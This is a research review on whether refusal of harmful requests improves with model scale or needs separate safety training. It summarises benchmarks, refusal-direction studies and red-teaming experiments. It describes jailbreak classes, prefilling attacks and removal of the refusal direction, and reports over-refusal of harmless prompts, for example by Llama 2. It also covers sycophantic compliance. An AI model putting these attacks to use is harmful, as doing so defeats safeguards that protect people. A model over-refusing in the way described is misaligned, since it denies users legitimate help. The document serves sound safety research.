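# Does Refusal of Harmful Requests Improve with Model Scale, or Must It Be Trained Separately?

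## What refusal is, how models learn it and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting what comes next in a text, one word fragment at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models into assistants that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Some requests would help the user hurt someone, and developers want the assistant to decline them. This is called refusal. Developers also want the assistant to answer all other requests, which is a separate problem.

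The questions "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" share most of their words, but a model should refuse the first and answer the second, which asks how to stop a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test built from such contrasts. It has 250 harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts that the researchers made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible.

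A model may get both questions right simply because it is big and capable enough to understand them, or developers may have to teach it separately. If refusal improves with scale alone, developers who build more capable models will get this part of safety without extra work. If it doesn't, a developer who skips the safety work will end up with a model that is just as likely to help with harmful requests and much more capable of carrying them out.

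### How a model comes to refuse

Training has two stages. In pretraining, a developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The result is a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text from other models, followed by post-training toward an assistant that behaves according to a published statement of values.

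The pretraining objective does not reward declining a request. A base model continues a document the way similar documents tend to continue, and on the internet a question tends to be followed by an answer. Sometimes it is followed by a refusal, so base models may sometimes refuse too. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) includes a test of this, which runs the XSTest prompts on Olmo-3-7B-Base, a base model with seven billion parameters, and on two post-trained models from the same family for comparison. Still, developers of commercial assistants have not found pretraining sufficient. Röttger and colleagues report that an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe prompts, and OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them.

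Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives three examples of safety training methods: supervised fine-tuning on refusal examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to teach a model to refuse. The developer collects conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests, and trains the model on them with much the same objective as in pretraining. The model learns to refuse such requests because refusals follow them in the training conversations.

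In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of the model's answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and can then score new answers. The developer trains the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the raters prefer a polite refusal over instructions for a robbery, the assistant becomes more likely to refuse such requests. Constitutional AI replaces many of these human comparisons with judgments by a model that applies a written list of principles.

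Many recent assistants reason in writing before they answer, and reinforcement learning shapes both the reasoning and the answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reasoning lets the company's models follow specific written policies and better resist attempts to bypass them.

All of these methods can make a model refuse too much. A model rewarded only for refusing harmful requests can earn the full reward by refusing everything. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a milder and more common outcome, in which strengthening safety training to raise refusal of toxic prompts also raises refusal of prompts that merely look toxic, including the Python question. To counter this, developers also train models to answer harmless prompts. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on harmless prompts is the average of two scores, one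 from a reward model that favors helpful answers and one from a language model that checks whether the answer is a refusal.

A refusal that a user sees may come from a classifier rather than from the model. Classifiers are separate programs that developers run alongside their models, and they read the request or the answer and can block either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a post by the research organization FAR.AI, uses the word "safeguards" for refusal training, classifiers and monitors of the model's reasoning. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers a wider set of measures, including removing dangerous material from pretraining data and controlling who gets access.

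A product's safeguards can block a request that its underlying model would answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A request in those fields may therefore be blocked in Fable and answered in Mythos, even though the two have the same size and capability. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran the refusal tests in their system cards without the outer filters, so those scores describe the model and not the whole product.

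### Three scores that come apart

A model that "refuses better" may be scoring better on any of three measurements, and it can improve on one while getting worse on another.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. In the basic test, the requests are plain, with no attempt to trick the model. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write the over-refusal rate as P(refusal | benign prompt) and pair it with a harmful compliance rate, P(unsafe output | toxic prompt).

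*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* labels refusal and harm separately because a response that doesn't refuse a harmful prompt has not necessarily complied with it. The model might change the subject, for instance. A weak model can also try to help and get everything wrong, which makes it look safer than its behavior warrants.

A model can also refuse a request and still help with the harm. Anthropic measures a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the answer did not facilitate the harm. Fable 5.1 lost points on this measure, mostly on questions about illegal drugs, because it tended to decline the explicit request and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm. Many of those answers would have counted as refusals.

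Refusal can also be tested with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model fulfil a request it would otherwise refuse. The usual score is the attack success rate, which means little unless we know whether the attacker could adapt and how many tries they had. OpenAI reports both static and adaptive tests for GPT-6 Astra. The static test uses a fixed set of attack prompts. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them.

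The number of attempts changes the picture drastically. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards around half the time when they had 10 attempts. Setting the formula equal to 0.5 with n = 10 gives p ≈ 0.067. The same system could therefore accurately be reported as having an attack success rate of 7 percent per attempt or 50 percent per attacked request. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures, but the two ways of counting still give different rates.

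A hypothetical example shows why no single score is enough. Four models each receive 100 harmful requests, ten jailbreak attempts for each of those requests, and 100 harmless requests that look harmful.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Attacked requests that yield the harmful answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 |
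| Reacts to alarming words | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Tells the requests apart | 95 | 10 | 2 |

A model needs to be scored on both harmful and harmless requests. The model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate and a perfect record under attack, although nobody would want to use it, and the model that refuses nothing has a perfect over-refusal score. Judged only on harmful requests, the word-reacting model would also look close to the one that tells requests apart, even though it turns away 40 in 100 legitimate users and gives in to most attackers. For this reason, the public safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusal of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving refusal more weight.

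Real models have come close to the extremes. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues tested three models, two of them both with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts). The figures below count only full refusals, not answers that mix refusal with compliance.

| Model and setting | Harmful prompts fully refused | Harmless prompts fully refused |
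|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4, standard system prompt | 97.5% | 6.4% |

With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 harmless questions in *XSTest* that use violent words in a safe setting, such as a video game. The test is now too easy for most newer models. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, lists it as saturated, so it no longer separates good models well. On Anthropic's own set of harmless prompts, Fable 5.1 refused none without a system prompt.

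How often a model refuses is a poor guide to whether it refuses the right requests. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for a tradeoff between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 models with openly available parameters and found essentially no correlation (−0.032). On OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Airavata 7B refused 40.7 percent of the harmless prompts and still produced unsafe output for 11.7 percent of the toxic ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, both figures were below 1 percent.

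These numbers also depend on how refusals are identified. Röttger and colleagues compared human annotators with a search for stock phrases and with GPT-4 as a judge. For Mistral 7B on harmful prompts, the humans counted 36 percent of responses as full or partial refusals, the phrase search 7.5 percent, and GPT-4 27.5 percent. The phrase search also produced false positives, such as a sympathetic answer about a dead hamster that began with "I'm sorry". The three methods agreed on which models refused most and least. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges and found that the judges largely agreed about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance. A gap of a few points between studies with different judges is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

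### What "scale" can mean

"Scale", like "refusal", is ambiguous. Model size is the number of parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which for a standard model is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of training text). Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. Training one with 60 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes the same number, although the model is more than seven times as large. Pretraining scale covers parameters, data and operations.

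General capability is how well a model performs across tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it improves with scale, better algorithms and better data. Two models with the same pretraining scale can therefore differ a great deal in capability.

A developer's newest flagship model usually uses more compute than the last one and scores higher on capability tests. It also benefits from another year of safety research, and its developers know which jailbreaks worked on earlier models. Charts of refusal against release date, compute or capability will therefore tend to look similar, and a gain in capability can be mistaken for a gain in safety, which critics call safetywashing.

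Release dates can even affect how a test is built. OpenAI's static jailbreak prompts came from automated attackers instructed to beat its earlier models, and OpenAI says those models' lower scores are to be expected. Some of the newer model's lead on such a test therefore comes from the test's design.

### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

The scale hypothesis holds that refusal improves with pretraining scale and the capability it brings. A more capable model better understands the purpose of a request, so it should recognize more harmful requests, including disguised ones, and stop mistaking the Python question for a threat.

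According to the investment hypothesis, refusal depends on how much data, computing and staff time a developer puts into safety training. On this view, capability lets a model understand that a request is harmful, but the tendency to decline it has to come from training.

The policy hypothesis holds that refusal follows neither, because developers choose what their models should refuse. Even a rich and careful developer may want its models to refuse little. For example, when Röttger and colleagues shared Mistral 7B's unsafe answers with its developer, the company added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated.

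To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers have to vary model scale while keeping safety training the same, then vary safety training while keeping scale the same. When they compare models of different sizes, the examples, methods and amount of safety training all have to match. Otherwise, the comparison is weak evidence.

| Hypothesis | Scale rises, safety training stays the same | Safety training rises, scale stays the same |
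|---|---|---|
| Scale | More harmful requests refused, fewer successful attacks, less over-refusal | Little change |
| Investment | Little change | More harmful requests refused, fewer successful attacks; less over-refusal only if the developer also trains against it |
| Policy | No consistent direction | No consistent direction, unless the developer's rules change too |

The policy hypothesis predicts that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise and fall together. Suppose a model estimates how harmful each request is and refuses everything above a cut-off. A policy change moves the cut-off. If the developer lowers it, the model refuses more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Scale or investment would have to improve the estimates, which would let the model refuse more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones at the same time.

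How often a model refuses is partly a setting, and some changes in deployed models look very much like a moved cut-off. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67 percent of harmful requests and over-refused 0 percent of harmless ones. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app and the same model parameters, the figures were 99.53 and 0.34 percent. A safety system prompt had a much larger effect on Mistral 7B, raising its full refusals of harmful prompts from 23.5 to 87.5 percent. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that refusal can become more conservative for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

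Some results are hard to explain if refusal simply improves with scale. Llama 2 70B was ten times the size of Mistral 7B and generally more capable, yet it refused harmless requests far more often. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful contexts in its safety training, and that the model learned to react to the words themselves. They could not check because Meta had not published the data. More recently, Fable 5.1 beat its predecessor Mythos 5 on most capability tests but had a lower harmless response rate without a system prompt, 94.67 percent against 97.09 percent. The gap is small and the grading was deliberately strict, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if each more capable model refused better.

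Al Hasan and Biswas come closer to a general test. They found that refusal behavior is more stable within a family of models than across families, and they conclude that post-training shapes it more than size does. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), and the Llama models they followed across generations all had seven or eight billion parameters, so size hardly varied. Refusal behavior would also be stable within a family if each company kept to its own policy, so the finding does not distinguish the effect of investment from that of policy.

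More than one hypothesis could be true. Each might explain a different score, with policy determining the refusal of plain requests, investment improving resistance to attack and capability reducing over-refusal. Or scale might help only after safety training, because a more capable model learns more from the same refusal examples. In that case, refusal would improve with size among models given identical safety training, but not among base models.

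New releases seldom show whether scale or separate training improved refusal, because model capability and training methods usually change together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. Changing the threshold for refusal could not by itself produce both improvements. Investment in safety training may well be the reason, but Astra is also the more capable model, and the scale hypothesis predicts the same result.

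## Why scale might or might not bring refusal: arguments and evidence from inside models

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful and then decline it. There is a good argument that scale improves recognition, but it is much less clear whether scale also makes a model decline. Researchers have looked for an answer in how developers train models and in what happens inside them.

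### The case that scale helps

Many harmful requests look harmless on their own. A question about when a pharmacy's staff change shifts might come from a new employee or from someone planning a robbery, and a model can only tell which from clues elsewhere in the conversation. A more capable model should notice more of these clues.

A more capable model may need fewer safety examples too. Pretraining text already covers crimes, poisons and people saying no, so safety training may only have to connect them. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned pretrained models on responses alone, without the matching instructions. The models could still reject unsafe queries after learning a safety policy this way, even though the training never paired a refusal with a request. If larger models know more from pretraining, the same few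 refusals should have more effect on them. The researchers still had to supply those refusals, so their result suggests that a little safety training can be enough, not that models need none.

### The case against

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, made the first full case against relying on scale. They blamed the failures of safety training on competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

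Competing objectives are training goals that conflict. An assistant learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set these against each other. Refusing might then mean breaking an instruction that looks harmless, or writing something very unlikely given the text so far. Wei and colleagues point to the reinforcement learning objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that GPT-4 built on. In simplified form, training maximizes

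reward(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · log-likelihood of pretraining text.

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and β and γ are weights. The reward can favor refusal, while the other terms keep the model close to what it learned before. Adding parameters doesn't remove those terms, so Wei and colleagues conclude that scaling won't resolve the conflict. A model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better.

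This argument is open to dispute. A larger model might satisfy all the terms at once more easily, since refusing to plan a robbery barely reduces its accuracy in predicting ordinary text. The researchers also had no access to the internals of the commercial models they tested, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly.

Mismatched generalization occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form that its safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The table gives the share of requests that yielded the harmful answer.

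| Class of attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% |
| A hostile system prompt | 88% | 53% |
| Encoded requests | 3% | 34% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 resisted the role-play and system-prompt attacks better than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it did much worse on encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo looked safe on encoded requests mainly because it couldn't read them, and 91 percent of its answers were unclear. The two models differed in safety training as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. Still, GPT-4's safety training, though extensive, had not kept up with its ability to read encoded text.

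Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because the company had trained it to. But it complied with each of the 32 requests in at least one other form. Wei and colleagues therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Later work has mostly refined this account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a prominent hypothesis and reworks it around the kinds of language that training covers, but notes that researchers still don't fully understand why particular attacks succeed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that compound attacks, which combine techniques a model can withstand separately, provide evidence for mismatched generalization. The gap widens if capability spreads to new kinds of input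 faster than safety training does, but developers can extend safety training, so none of this shows that the gap has to widen with scale.

If refusal falls behind capability, the potential harm grows with model size. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* removes the safety behavior from Llama 3 models and tests their remaining capabilities. Larger models had more dangerous capabilities once the safeguards were removed.

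### The refusal direction

With open models, researchers can look for the mechanism itself. As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones gives

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless),

where h stands for the activations at a chosen layer and token. The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction of this kind controlled refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they removed it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Researchers still extract such directions from newer models, including Qwen3-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026).

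A single direction does not fully account for refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for directions that influence refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found cones of up to five dimensions, containing infinitely many such directions. They also found directions that barely affected one another, which suggests that several separate mechanisms contribute to refusal.

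Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal and related behavior, from hate speech to questions with missing information, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The categories had clearly different directions, with similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused.

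The intervention made models more willing to refuse but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which resembles the moved cut-off in the policy hypothesis. Models may judge harm separately from deciding whether to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. If scale improves only that representation, a larger model could recognize more harmful requests and still comply with them.

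### Refusal before safety training

Some refusal comes from pretraining. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90 percent. Both groups refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models were refusing selectively. The researchers counted only answers that opened with common refusal phrases, so they probably missed some refusals.

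In the base versions of Qwen and Gemma too, removing the refusal direction nearly eliminated refusals, and adding it raised the refusal rate above 88 percent. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism these models already had.

The two models may have learned to refuse from other assistants. Both came out after ChatGPT, whose refusals had already spread across the web. Commenters on the post added that the developers of Qwen2, a later version, pretrained it partly on instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. A base model trained on such data has already had something close to safety training.

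LLaMA 1 is a useful check because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the direction did not stop them. When Kissane and colleagues added a direction taken from the base model, the model often refused by claiming not to understand or not to be able to help. They caution that LLaMA 1 was also less capable, which could explain the difference.

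In a further test in the comments, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused only 13 percent of harmful requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, in many cases by claiming to be unable to help. Pythia was the largest of the four models, so its low rate suggests that training data and prompting matter more than parameter count, at least in this range.

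### The first words of an answer

Safety training can produce refusals without changing much of what a model would write after the first few words. For a harmful answer h to a request x, the probability splits into two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

If training makes h₁, the opening token of a harmful answer, very unlikely, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if the rest of the model's behavior stays the same. Developers seldom train a model on what to do once a harmful answer has started, so this shortcut is usually enough for the full reward.

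Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found evidence in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. When they compared predictions token by token over harmful answers, each chat model differed most from its base model in those first tokens. The two chat models opened with stock refusal phrases in more than 96 percent of 330 tests with harmful requests.

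The researchers then gave the base models the opening of a refusal. With the most effective opening, Llama's rate of harmful output fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent and Gemma's from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models could already continue a refusal and mainly needed help starting one.

Prefilling attacks, which bypass the usual opening of an answer, exploit this weakness. They succeeded on 42 to 57 percent of requests to the Llama chat model. Qi and colleagues then trained the model on 256 safety examples, in which an answer starts out harmful and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. Afterward, the attacks succeeded on less than 5 percent of requests, and the model's score on a general test of answer quality barely changed.

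The model had the same number of parameters before and after, so the improvement came from training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly found that presenting the safety training in stages made the suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100, averaged over three models. The usual shallow training also helps explain why later fine-tuning can remove refusal so quickly.

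A model can continue a harmful answer even when its activations clearly register the harm, so a strong internal signal of harm is not enough for refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the classifier separated plainly harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. A prefilling attack cut that model's refusals from 100 to 3 percent, although the requests it answered had registered as strongly harmful. The attack could not have removed this signal, because the model processes the request before the attack takes effect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that this kind of signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer goes on.

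### Less flattery, but not more refusal

Another way to test the competing objectives explanation is to make models less eager to please. If that eagerness is why they comply with harmful requests, they should then refuse more. In September 2026, Wang, Zou and Wu tried this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* by reducing sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

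Researchers trained three Qwen3.5 base models on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In some runs, they also added a sycophancy-related signal to the model's activations during training and removed it before testing. Because the signal produced some of the sycophancy, the parameters had less of it to learn.

In the largest model, this reduced sycophantic answers from 345 to 131 out of 400, compared with ordinary training on the same data. Refusals of harmful requests rose only from 237 to 242 out of 296. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 percentage points and refusal by 7. Adding signals unrelated to sycophancy sometimes raised refusal just as much.

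The method had a larger effect when users praised the model or pressed it to comply. Ordinary sycophancy training had cut the largest model's refusal rate under pressure from 91.9 to 64.2 percent, and a stronger version of the signal brought it back to 90.5 percent. Wang and colleagues selected particular training settings for the test, which makes this recovery harder to interpret. With the smallest model's setting, refusal of plain requests rose from 41.9 to 75.7 percent, but it fell at half that signal strength.

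Safety evidently consists of several traits that don't always rise or fall together. A combined safety score could improve because a model flatters less, while its refusal of harmful requests stays the same. We can therefore infer little about refusal from evidence that scale reduces another bad behavior.

### Do these effects change with size?

Few of these studies compare models of different sizes within the same family. The table lists those comparisons and one from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which looks at how models word their refusals.

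| Measurement | Models | Result, from smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused by base models (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 35B-A3B | 41.9%, 87.2%, 88.9% |
| Dimensions of refusal cones (Wollschläger and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 14B | Larger models appear to support more |
| Requests still refused under a prefilling attack (Kwon) | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3%, 5%, 24% |
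| The same | Phi-3 3.8B, 14B | 0%, 15% |
| Average difference in features of refusal wording (*You Shouldn't Have Asked*) | Llama 8B and 70B | 2.4 points |
| The same | Qwen3 8B and 32B | 8.7 points |

The base-model figures are the best support here for the scale hypothesis. Refusal doubled between two and nine billion parameters but barely changed at larger sizes. Some of the increase may be an artifact, because repetitive and unclear answers counted as failures to refuse, and small models may produce more of them. Qwen's pretraining data could also contain examples of assistants refusing. If so, the larger models may have learned more from the same examples, which would mean scale helps by making safety data more effective.

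Larger models also kept more of their refusals under prefilling attacks, though most requests still got through. Size may not be the cause, because Kwon describes the 14-billion-parameter model as heavily safety-trained. The refusal cones are harder to interpret. The largest Qwen 2.5 model in that comparison represents each token with 5,120 numbers and the smallest with 1,536, so the largest has more room for separate directions. Having more directions that control refusal also does not mean that a model refuses the right requests more often.

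The near-perfect result at 1.5 billion parameters leaves little room for scale to improve recognition of plainly worded harmful requests. Scale could still matter a great deal for recognizing disguised ones. Kwon's classifier gave much weaker scores to harmful requests worded differently from those in its training data, so we can't use it to judge how well small models recognize such requests.

Studies of model internals are good at showing what safety training changes, such as whether it strengthens an existing mechanism or how far into an answer its effect reaches, but much worse at showing what scale changes. They require access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers can't study the largest commercial models this way. Developers who do publish the parameters of a model family rarely give a full account of the safety training at each size. A larger model might refuse more because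 it learned more from the same examples or because its developer gave it better ones, and researchers can't tell which from its activations alone.

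## Experiments that vary model size, reasoning time or attacker strength

New releases usually change model size and safety training together, but researchers can run experiments that try to vary one factor at a time, such as model size, reasoning time or attacker strength. Most of these experiments measure resistance to attack, so they provide less evidence about refusal of plain harmful requests.

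### Human attackers and three model sizes

In an early experiment at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*) paid 324 crowdworkers to red-team language models, which means attacking them to find their flaws. The workers tried to make an assistant produce harmful or offensive text in conversation. They made 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which model they were talking to.

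Each size came in four versions:

- The plain version had one sample conversation in its prompt and no safety measure.
- The prompted version had 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection sampling version wrote 16 answers and showed the worker the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful.
- The last version had reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the same scoring model.

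Only the version trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as it grew, and only on one of two measures. Its harmlessness score, which the scoring model gave to the worst answer in each conversation, improved with size, while the other versions' scores stayed flat. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any version.

There are good reasons to doubt even the positive result. The researchers tested the model with the same kind of score that reinforcement learning had trained it to maximize. Larger assistants also learned from larger scoring models, since each scoring model was the same size as its assistant. Human raters often disagreed about which attacks had worked, and their agreement was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect.

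Three sizes are also too few to establish a trend. A straight line has a slope and an intercept, so three points leave only one spare piece of information for estimating the noise. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, gives a formula for the margin of error of such a slope when the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale:

margin = t · σ / √S, with S = (R ln 10)² · m(m + 1) / [12(m − 1)].

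Here m is the number of sizes, R is the range they span in powers of ten, σ is the scatter around the line, and t is the multiplier for a 95 percent interval with m − 2 degrees of freedom. Seven sizes spanning a factor of 100 give a margin of 0.63σ. Anthropic's three sizes give about 6σ, nearly ten times as much. With a margin that wide, there could be real trends where the lines look flat, and the rising line could be noise.

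### Sizes within a family

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a standard set of 510 harmful tasks and used it to test 18 attack methods on 33 models. To study size, they compared models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from six families, under four of the attacks. They found no correlation between size and robustness within families. Robustness differed greatly between families, so they concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

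HarmBench mostly avoids mistaking incompetence for safety. An attack counts as successful if the model clearly tries to carry out the harmful task, even if it does so badly. The exception is copyrighted text, which the model must reproduce. On those tasks, attack success rose in the largest models, probably because the smaller ones couldn't recite the text.

Models in the same family often share much of their training, so comparing them removes some of the differences between developers. But Mazeika and colleagues did not train the models, so they could not ensure that every size had received the same safety training. The policy hypothesis could explain the similarity within families, as it could Al Hasan and Biswas's finding.

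### Larger models without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) thought that three model sizes were too few to show a clear trend, so they tested many more. Most of their models were classifiers, which read a text and choose one of two labels, such as spam or not spam.

Using classifiers made attack success easy to measure, because an attack works if it changes a correct label to a wrong one. With an assistant, someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Even very small models can classify well, and one with 7.6 million parameters identified spam with 98 percent accuracy. The researchers could therefore compare models across three orders of magnitude in size.

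The researchers used two model families. Pythia has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens. Qwen2.5, which they used in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, is newer and performs better, but its developer disclosed less about its training.

The researchers trained each base model on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks included spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and deciding which of two words was longer. They then attacked the models with random text, with a white-box attack that used the model's internals, and with a black-box attack that did not. They measured attack success only on examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not count as successful attacks.

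Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the white-box attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, Pythia's size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models did somewhat better on film reviews but no better on spam.

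Howe and colleagues also tested the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. These models had already received safety training, and here every increase in size made them more resistant to attack. Refusal of the plain requests, without any attack, also rose from about 56 percent in the smallest model to 98 percent in the largest. The researchers think larger models learned more from safety training. This is plausible, but they could not check whether Qwen's developer had trained every size in the same way.

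Later studies also found mixed results. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that larger Qwen2.5 assistants resisted a white-box attack better, but that size alone does not consistently improve robustness. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models with one, three and eight billion parameters, none of which were known to have been trained against attacks. The three-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one class of attack worked better on larger models.

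*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues the opposite, based on theory and tests on 21 pretrained models. It concludes that larger models are better at learning a task from examples in a prompt that an attacker has tampered with. The tests measured whether models still got the task right, not whether they refused anything. Models that were bad at the task to begin with showed almost no robustness, so the result partly reflects ordinary competence. The trend also wasn't perfectly smooth, since a model with three billion parameters slightly outscored one with seven billion.

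### What adversarial training costs at each size

Howe and colleagues then gave their classifiers adversarial training, which means attacking a model and training it to respond correctly to the attacked examples. In each round, they created 200 new attacked examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. With more rounds, attack success fell below 5 percent for models of every size.

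Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they were more sample-efficient. But each round took more compute because they have more parameters, and they used more compute in total.

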